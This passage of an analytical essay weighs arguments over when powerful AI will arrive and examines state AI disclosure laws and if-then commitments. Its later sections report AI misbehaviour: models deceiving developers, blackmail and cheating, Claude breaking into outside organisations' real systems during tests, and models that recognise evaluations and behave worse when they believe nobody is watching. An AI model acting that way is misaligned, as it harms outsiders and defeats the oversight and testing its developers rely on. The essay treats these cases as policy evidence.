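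The formula also shows why a doubling of speed is weak evidence against a bottleneck. AI can double a project's speed by saving only half the time. If waiting for experiments took up 30% of the time, research could double in speed but never exceed 3.3 times its original pace. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled is therefore compatible with a limit not far above the present pace.

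But the share of tasks that AI can't do may keep shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both making AI researchers cheaper to run and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. If this share falls by 1% for every 1% improvement in technology, doubling the technology level halves the share and doubles the maximum speedup. If it falls by only half a percent, the same doubling cuts a share of 10% to about 7% and raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to about 14 times. So how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks may matter more than how many remain today. However, the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which even a more capable AI may not be able to do without.

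#### Can labor replace chips?

A good researcher can sometimes learn as much from one well-designed experiment as a careless one learns from ten. To that extent, labor can replace computing power. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, or `σ`. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

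`F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)`, with `ρ = (σ − 1)/σ`

where `K` is the computing power used for research, `L` is the labor of people and AI, and `γ` is the weight on computing power. When `σ` is exactly 1, the formula becomes `K^γ × L^(1−γ)`. The table shows how many times research effort grows if AI multiplies labor while the number of chips stays fixed, with equal weights on the two inputs.

| Elasticity `σ` | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor |
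|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If `σ` is 2.58, a data center full of AI researchers would transform the field, but if it is 0.5, they would barely double the field's research effort, no matter how many there were. Whitfill and Wu conclude that self-improvement on a fixed supply of chips could plausibly become explosive if `σ` is above 1. If `σ` is below 1, it could do so only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. They find that fairly implausible, and it would mean that human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves.

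The first estimate of `σ` was based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and computation from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies responded by using far more computation per employee, that suggests the two inputs can replace each other. Each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computation went with a 2.58% rise in computation per employee, so the estimate was 2.58.

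The second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw computation. Researchers have to test many ideas at close to the size of the largest models, so as those models grow, each test takes more computation. Better algorithms don't help, because they also increase the effective size of the largest models. In this version the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra labor would be useless without extra experiments.

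So the same 27 data points give opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them, and the data are too weak to support either one firmly. They had a figure for the research share of computation at only one company in one year, and assumed that every company used a third as much computation for research as for training in every year. The second calculation is therefore partly circular, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong.

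The data also stop in 2024, before AI did much research, so they show only how far human researchers could make up for a lack of chips. AI might be better at it. A company can run only a few experiments on models as large as those in use today, but if an AI could learn the same things from runs a thousandth as large, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many. This is the best reply to the bottleneck argument, but it depends on research judgment, which METR found to be AI's weakest skill.

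Later work has narrowed the question without answering it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on computing power mixed. It also reports Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of `r`, the returns to research in the simple model of self-improvement, which ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. An explosion requires `r` to be above 1 if research needs only labor, but above 2 if research depends equally on labor and a fixed supply of chips. Whether these estimates point to an explosion or a gradual slowdown therefore depends on how much research relies on chips, which is uncertain.

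Chips are also needed for several purposes at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiments, running AI researchers and training the final model as separate uses of computing power, and adds human labor and data as other possible bottlenecks. More efficient software may relieve one shortage but leave another. For example, a company could run many more AI researchers, but they might all have to wait for the same experiments. If the missing input is data about how cells respond to a drug, collecting it still requires growing the cells.

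A bottleneck of this kind would slow AI research without stopping it, because companies keep adding chips. Even at its average growth rate from 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon would take about three years to reach one working year. Someone who expects powerful AI in the 2050s needs another reason, such as a large gap between what METR measures and what experts do.

### Work without a clear answer

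Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argues for such a gap using AI's greatest success. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the proof amazing but notes that Claude had several months of guidance from Alpöge, Lean to check its arguments, and Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds, possibly thousands, of people had built over years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a remarkable result that led to little else.

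Part of Marcus's argument already looks dated. He thought current AI could not have proved the hypothesis without a person to guide it, but ten days later Anthropic posted the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, which an internal model had found. The comparison with Deep Blue is also too harsh, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and runs experiments. But his point about checking still holds, because neither result shows how well AI does when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

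In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different objection to the same result. They argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and should give them insight. This is not a reason to doubt the result, since a computer-checked proof is enough to establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But they do identify a way Claude fell short of experts here, by failing to explain its discovery so that colleagues could build on it. Powerful AI would have to do this in most fields.

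#### A controlled test with programmers

Few studies compare the same kind of real work with and without AI. The clearest example is an experiment METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who maintained open-source software. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, each of an hour or two, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers took longer when they could use AI. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) reported the results in February.

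| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers in early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taken at face value, the later results suggest a modest benefit but are also consistent with no benefit. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because programmers were avoiding the half of the experiment without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One reported leaving out work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people who didn't want to give up AI. And some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running,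 which made the recorded times less reliable.

The experiment is now a poor guide to how much AI helps, because the models of late 2026 are far better than the ones it tested. Its early 2025 result is still a useful warning. Scores on programming tests were rising fast at the time, and a forecaster could easily have assumed that AI was speeding up experienced programmers when it was slowing them down. Forecasters could make the same mistake today about law or medicine. But a gap between test scores and real work can also close quickly. The returning programmers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster in less than a year. The two results come from different tasks and the second has a wide margin of error, but METR's conversations with the programmers also suggest that AI had begun to speed them up.

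No comparable experiment covers a whole job over several months. The closest is Epoch AI's trial of six models on its own staff's tasks, which had no control group.

#### Tacit and physical skills

Much expert work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people use but can't write down. An experienced biologist may notice that a culture looks unhealthy before any instrument shows it. A manager may be able to tell that a colleague doesn't mean it when they say a deadline is fine. Models learn mostly from text, so their training data contains relatively little of this knowledge, and they can't practice using it millions of times as they can with code.

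Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, has no body, so it wouldn't need a biologist's manual skill. But it would need to direct experiments better than the best biologists, which includes knowing what tends to go wrong. An AI could ask a technician to describe the culture or send a photograph, and it could learn from thousands of laboratories at once, which no person can do. But somebody would have to collect that experience first. This seems like a good reason to expect powerful AI some years after an automated coder, but a weaker reason to expect a gap of decades, because companies would have a strong incentive to record the work their models were bad at.

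### Do language models lack something essential?

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to found AMI Labs, which builds what he calls world models. A world model predicts how an action would change the current state of the world, so a system with a good world model could compare several plans before acting. LeCun thinks language models can't do this reliably and that using them as agents is therefore a mistake.

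At a lecture in April 2026, LeCun described current systems as "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His forecast rules out powerful AI before about 2031 but doesn't include a date for its arrival. Like Anthropic, whose investors are betting that he is wrong, LeCun has a financial interest in the answer. AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion from investors who are betting that he is right.

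Some heads of leading laboratories agreed with him at the start of the year. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the World Economic Forum in January that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hassabis said this before any of the year's major results in mathematics.

#### Which claims have been overtaken?

LeCun's best-known technical argument dates from 2023. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance `e` of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that an output of `n` tokens contains no error is `(1 − e)^n`. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. By this argument, long pieces of work should almost always fail.

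The arithmetic is right, but errors are not independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that a model looks back over its own output as it writes, and that error rates sometimes fall partway through a sequence. Models can also revise their work. Claude could use Lean to find and fix mistakes in the Riemann proof, which has 17 million lines. If any single mistake had been fatal, even an error rate of one in a million per line would have made success practically impossible.

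Newer versions of the argument are more careful but can have the same weakness. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a ceiling on what any model can achieve on a writing task, then analyzes how quality falls as the output gets longer. Its proof assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This may be reasonable for an answer that a model writes in one go, but it doesn't hold for an agent that tests its program and rewrites it to fix errors.

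Models may struggle with long tasks less because of the length than because of how much information they have to combine. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) reexamines five papers often cited as evidence that models fail on long tasks. In one, GPT-4o judged claims about long novels. It was right on 60% of the pairs of claims that could be checked against a single sentence and on 42% of those that required understanding the whole book. GPT-4o is an old model, so the scores no longer matter, but the pattern fits models' weakness at open-ended work, where an answer often depends on many scattered facts and no checker catches the mistakes.

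Other claims have held up less well. While still at Meta, LeCun said that to reach human-level intelligence, AI would need world models learned from the senses, consistent memory, planning and reasoning, among other things (transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). A model that works for 11 days on Fermat's Last Theorem and finishes the proof can plan and reason, at least in mathematics. In 2025, Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took the failure of reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi as a sign that reasoning would not rescue language models. Those models may well have failed as described, but the broader conclusion proved wrong in less than two years.

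In Seoul in October, LeCun granted that language models excel at coding and mathematics, which he described as predictable sequences, but said the physical world is far less predictable. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) quotes his two favorite examples: no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere a person could, though teenagers learn to drive in a few hours. According to *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026), he sees the problem as a lack of reliable understanding of cause and effect. He also said that outside mathematics and software, AI only replays what people already know, and that progress will come gradually in one field after another, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

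LeCun's two exceptions, mathematics and software, weaken his conclusion more than he seems to allow, because AI research consists largely of both. If AI can find new ideas in these fields, it may be able to improve itself, and perhaps to invent the world models that LeCun wants. Amodei's definition of powerful AI also allows for architectures other than language models. Powerful AI could therefore arrive sooner than LeCun expects even if he is right about language models.

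LeCun's own research may even point to an earlier arrival. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study, published in October, in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero say a small model with good data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If that result holds up for harder problems, it counts against relying on size alone, and whoever finds the right design won't need many more chips to use it.

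### Slow diffusion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and adoption. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, gives the example of legal research. Training a better language model is an advance in methods, building a reliable research tool with it is an application, and persuading law firms to use the tool throughout their work is adoption.

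Each step has its own obstacles. A model that drafts good contracts in a test may invent a precedent once in two hundred documents, so someone has to build checks to catch such errors. A law firm then has to decide who is liable for mistakes, retrain its staff and change how it bills clients, which may take longer than building the tool. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan further divides diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and adaptation, when people reorganize what they do around the technology. He also stresses that tests of models don't show whether products are useful.

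This is a strong argument about the economy. It fits the lack of any large effect on GDP or employment so far. It also explains why a company can learn so little about next year's profits from progress on benchmarks.

Slow adoption is a much weaker argument about when powerful AI will arrive than about when it will change the economy. Suppose powerful AI exists in 2028 but hospitals, courts and factories take 15 years to reorganize around it. The economic statistics for 2035 might look much the same as if powerful AI arrived only in 2043. But in the first case, a few companies would by 2035 have had seven years with millions of copies of a system better than any human expert. Amodei makes this distinction when he argues that physical and institutional limits would delay the effects of powerful AI. People who predict early arrival and people who predict slow change may therefore agree more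 than they realize.

The companies that build AI also face few of the obstacles that slow hospitals. Their staff are enthusiastic, they can change their procedures, and their mistakes mostly cost them money. AI self-improvement requires only these companies to adopt AI, so it could happen while most of the economy hardly used it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) notes that interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They found this strange, because one product should not change anyone's view of AI's trajectory so much. By the same standard, one famous proof doesn't refute their thesis. A long run of such results is harder to dismiss, but it mostly concerns methods, and their thesis depends on what happens after methods improve.

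Critics reply that the comparison with electricity is misleading because AI can help with its own adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to the essay, suggests that the idea is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and emphasizes how much superintelligent AI might change. Factories had to rebuild their floors to benefit from electric motors, but an AI that works like a remote employee could use a company's existing software and email and help redesign the rest. It still couldn't grant itself a medical license or make a patient trust it, so diffusion would probably be faster than in the past but not immediate.

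Slow adoption could delay powerful AI. Training runs are expensive, and companies may be unable to pay for the next one if their revenue from customers grows too slowly.

### Money, electricity and local opposition

LeCun warned in June that a large bubble in the AI industry could burst, as *AI 대부 얀 르쿤 "머스크의 xAI는 실패작"* (남, 2026) reported. Shares in AI companies fell sharply that autumn. The Nasdaq Composite index, which includes many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on November 5, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Marcus thinks the drop was deserved because AI is still too unreliable for many uses and not profitable enough to justify the investment.

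A fall in share prices delays AI training only if it makes new data centers harder to finance, because the existing chips can still be used. When the largest companies paid for data centers out of profits, a sell-off would have mattered little. But The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that more cash goes out than comes in. This makes them more exposed to changes in lenders' and investors' views.

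By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised to spend $3 trillion, by Bloomberg's count, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some things unrelated to AI. Signed leases are hard to get out of, so commitments like these make a sudden halt in spending less likely and protect the supply of chips for the next year or two. Over a longer period they could reduce that supply, because a company that overpaid for its data centers would have less to spend on new ones.

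OpenAI's finances are more fragile. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, little changed in two months, though the company says it is growing rapidly (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, 2026). In the third quarter it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Investors have to supply the difference. If they refused, OpenAI would have to train smaller models or train them less often. The field as a whole might lose much less time, because a competitor with more money could rent the same chips, perhaps at a lower price.

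Local opposition can block construction of the data centers that training runs need. On November 3, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and went against data centers in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). A company can usually look for another site, but the delay becomes serious if the towns that refuse are the ones with spare electricity, or if enough places refuse that new sites become scarce. Local votes in ten states are probably not enough to cause a serious delay, though statewide limits might be.

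How long a real shortage of chips would delay powerful AI depends on how much it would also slow software progress. Suppose that more chips and better software each triple effective compute every year, and that powerful AI needs 81 times as much as companies have today. Reaching that level would take two years with both. If the supply of chips stopped growing and software kept its pace, it would take four. If software also improved only half as fast, because researchers had too few chips for their experiments, it would take eight. Even then, powerful AI would arrive in 2034 instead of 2028, well before the median date of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

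## What is the case for narrow rules based on evidence?

People who favor narrow rules argue that governments don't yet know enough about the dangers of advanced AI to write good rules against them. They want laws that first make AI companies disclose what they know, then stricter rules for any dangers the disclosures reveal. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind. Disclosure has already exposed some worrying facts, but it is much worse at showing that a model is safe, and it depends heavily on what companies look for and choose to share.

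### Amodei's argument

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei separates what companies do voluntarily from what governments force them to do. If Anthropic spends money guarding against a danger that turns out not to exist, it bears most of the loss itself. A law can destroy economic value, and it imposes similar costs on companies that doubt the danger, who Amodei grants might be right.

A rule may also fail to reduce the danger. Amodei's example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic repeatedly drew lines that seemed important in advance and looked silly later. A company can rewrite its policy, but a legislature may take years to amend a law. Amodei worries that a law full of pointless tests would be "safety theater" that wastes time without making anyone safer, and that the backlash would discredit safety legislation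 in general.

Amodei therefore wants rules to be simple and narrowly targeted. He would support much stronger rules if there were stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail about the danger to write a rule that might work. Suppose tests showed that models sometimes deceive their developers, but nobody knew why. A legislature would have good evidence of a problem but wouldn't know whether to require different training, require closer monitoring or ban certain uses. In January Amodei saw a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, and by September he had moved toward supporting it.

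Amodei does not apply this standard to everything. He supports export controls on advanced chips to slow autocracies' progress toward powerful AI, and these controls restrict trade before anyone has misused such a system. He argues that they are simple and appear to mostly work. This suggests that he objects less to acting early than to complicated rules for something poorly understood.

### What regulators can't know in advance

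In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British academic David Collingridge pointed out that a new technology is easy to change while nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early years of the car thought the most serious problem was dust from unpaved roads. Strict rules written then would have dealt with dust and done little about crashes or exhaust fumes.

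People who favor narrow rules emphasize how little people know about a technology when it is new. This ignorance may be worse for AI than it was for cars, because even the developers can't reliably predict how a model will behave. Amodei describes training as closer to growing something than building it, and lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviors that have appeared. A regulator knows less than the developer, because it usually hasn't seen the unreleased models, the training data or the internal tests and has to rely on the company's account of them.

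A regulator that can't measure danger directly has to use a proxy, which can quickly go out of date. The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceed this threshold today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the frontier. The threshold can also miss capable models. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about a ninth as many in two years, and the laws would not cover it.

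Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. Disclosure laws fit this advice well, because a company that publishes a safety report loses little if the danger proves imaginary. But if nobody could undo the release of a dangerous model, the same advice would favor delaying it, because a delay can be reversed.

### How the state laws work

Amodei hopes disclosure will show how likely and how severe the risks are, so that later laws can target those supported by good evidence. He adds that the search must be honest enough to reveal evidence of safety too.

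California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) was the first of the three laws to take effect. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definitions.

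Most of the duties fall on large developers, but SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. It sets no fine for a smaller company that fails to do so. Amodei is therefore not quite right to write that SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply at all to companies below the revenue threshold.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what safeguards it then applies. The framework must also cover how the company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and how it manages models that only its own staff use. When it releases a model, it must summarize its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.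 California and Illinois protect employees working on safety who report a serious danger.

The laws define a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

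| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
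| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| State's first yearly report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

None of the three laws sets a standard for how safe a model must be. They require each company to follow its own framework and allow the state to fine it if it doesn't. A company that promises little can therefore comply easily, and any company can weaken its framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days. Because companies can change their safeguards without waiting for a legislature, the laws also don't go out of date the way Anthropic's own rules did.

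The fines are small for the companies they target. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September, so a $1 million fine is about eight minutes of its revenue. A fine might still embarrass a company or help people who are suing it, but a company that found a rule inconvenient could easily afford to break it.

The laws also became lighter as they passed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought it into line with California's law, SB 53. To satisfy that law's opponents, California legislators had raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits that would have started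 in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

They also took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. A state department now recommends changes each year, and the legislature can ignore them. This seems like a mistake even if you want light rules, because that approach depends on adjusting the rules as evidence comes in.

Illinois restored the audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and that its pay can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, so a favorable audit would not show that its models are safe. The Illinois General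 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of the bill before Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it, also gives the auditor access to the unredacted versions of published documents.

Evidence from these laws may reach the public slowly. All three exempt incident reports from public records laws, and the yearly summaries will be anonymous. If the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold between one summary and the next. State officials can share individual reports with other parts of government sooner, so legislators don't have to wait for the summary, though outside researchers may.

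### Other ways to produce evidence

Supporters of evidence-based policy want governments to seek evidence, not just wait for company reports. They have proposed that governments encourage companies to let outsiders test a model before release and to publish the conditions of the test. Readers need to know who paid for the test, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they were free to publish a bad result. Without these details, a reassuring report based on three days with the model may look the same as one based on three months.

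Tests are more useful if they measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do. Suppose 30% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory step with a model's help, and 27% can do it with a search engine. The model adds only three percentage points, so a rule aimed at it would do little, and controlling who can buy the materials might be better.

Governments could also collect reports of harm after release, as the US government does for cyberattacks. They would first have to decide who must report and what counts as harm. Independent researchers also need legal protection. They often have to get around a model's safeguards to find out whether someone could misuse it, which usually breaks the company's terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. A 2024 letter signed by 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbor, a promise that people who do such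 work in good faith and report what they find won't be punished for it.

Some measures are worth taking while the evidence is still weak because they help in any case. More secure software, for example, would stop human hackers as well as AI.

This leaves open how much evidence is enough. Medical regulators expect randomized trials, while economic policymakers accept theory and forecasts. Nobody can run a randomized trial of an AI catastrophe, so a legislator who insists on the medical standard will never act. Demanding more evidence can also serve companies that want to avoid regulation. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation, and fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change although their own reports predicted severe harm. AI companies are in a similar position, since they hold the best evidence about their models and many would profit from delay.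 Amodei asks for stronger evidence than existed in January but doesn't say how strong it must be.

### If-then commitments

One way to deal with this is to agree in advance on what evidence would be enough. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment if necessary (Karnofsky, 2024). Someone who expects powerful AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 can both sign, because the promise requires nothing of the company until the capability appears. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), also by Karnofsky, reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind and that sixteen companies had said they would write similar ones. These commitments were voluntary, but Karnofsky thought the same form could be useful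 to governments.

Suppose a government decides that no company should release a model that can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours unless it has strong safeguards. The company tests its models every three months and needs six months to build the safeguards. If it starts building them only when a test shows that a model can complete 40-hour tasks, they will be ready too late. A model could also cross a threshold just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, so the company needs up to nine months of warning. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete grows about 5.7 times in nine months (2.5 doublings). The company should therefore start work on the safeguards when a model can complete tasks of about seven hours (40 / 5.7).

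If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the trigger would have to be about an hour and a quarter. Many models would already have passed it, and the company would have to start at once. So an if-then rule doesn't require agreement on when powerful AI will arrive, but it requires a good estimate of how fast the relevant capability is growing. If progress speeds up unexpectedly, the rule will apply too late unless the company can hold the model back.

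Transformer points out that this is close to what some academics mean by evidence-based policy, since they also want a plan for how to respond to different possible findings. People who want proactive regulation could accept such a plan if the responses are strong enough.

The idea also depends on companies following through, and they may not. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical promise, made in 2020, to pause AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and companies have not paused. Amodei could reply that this is the kind of condition that looks important in advance and silly later, because a model that deceives researchers in a contrived experiment may be no danger to anyone. That is a reasonable reply for one condition, but a commitment can't restrain companies if they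 can dismiss each condition as silly once a model meets it.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR had extensive access to nonpublic data but could not settle whether the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that METR reviewed, lists a new version of the company's threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. The old threshold may have been badly drawn, which would be a good reason to change it. But a company that writes the condition, measures whether it has been met and can revise it has a lot of room to avoid the consequence. A legal if-then rule would work better if someone outside the company did at least the measuring.

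### Does disclosure produce the evidence?

Anthropic's risk reports are a favorable test of disclosure, because the company supports transparency laws and publishes a great deal, including a 186-page report in August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier.

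Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), then checked the argument about misalignment in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

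If the risk is low because the models are limited, that conclusion will no longer hold as they improve. A legislator would have to read the review, not just Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, to learn that this might not last.

The public also saw less than METR did. Anthropic removed examples from the public version of the report that led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR had only the internal version to go on and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during Anthropic's check. But a company with more to hide could have used the veto, and none of the three state laws would have prevented this.

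*Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the same report, still gives a reason to value disclosure. It discusses an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and a good deal of training that put grading pressure on the models' written reasoning. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write what graders like to see, which would make the reasoning less useful for catching bad behavior. Outsiders could hardly have discovered either problem on their own. Both are specific enough to write a rule about, and Amodei wanted disclosure to provide that kind of evidence.

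Mowshowitz (2026) raises a broader objection in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He praises parts of Anthropic's conduct but thinks its safety culture is still inadequate. He argues that the company looks good if its approach can solve the problems, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. The same applies to laws that make companies follow their own frameworks. Such laws can make careless companies behave more like careful ones, but full compliance won't help if even the careful ones don't know how to control a much more capable model. Supporters of narrow rules can answer that nobody knows how to write a law that solves the technical problem either. That answer works against detailed technical standards, but less well against a law that simply slows companies down.

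A company also can't disclose what it doesn't know. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organizations' real computer systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the internet. The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company noticed the missing records only in August, while assembling material for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The seven-month delay is discouraging, but the episode is a good argument for outside review, because preparing for one led Anthropic to the incident.

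State law might not have required a report of such an incident. The definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer and hurts nobody probably fits neither description. A narrow definition spares companies some paperwork but leaves out near misses like this, which are the most useful evidence for a policy of acting before a disaster. Extending the definition to serious unauthorized actions against outsiders would be easy, and the rule would still be light.

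### Tests that models recognize

Test results are less reliable if a model can tell it is being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's pre-release tests as tests. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, and it behaved worse. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its argument that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

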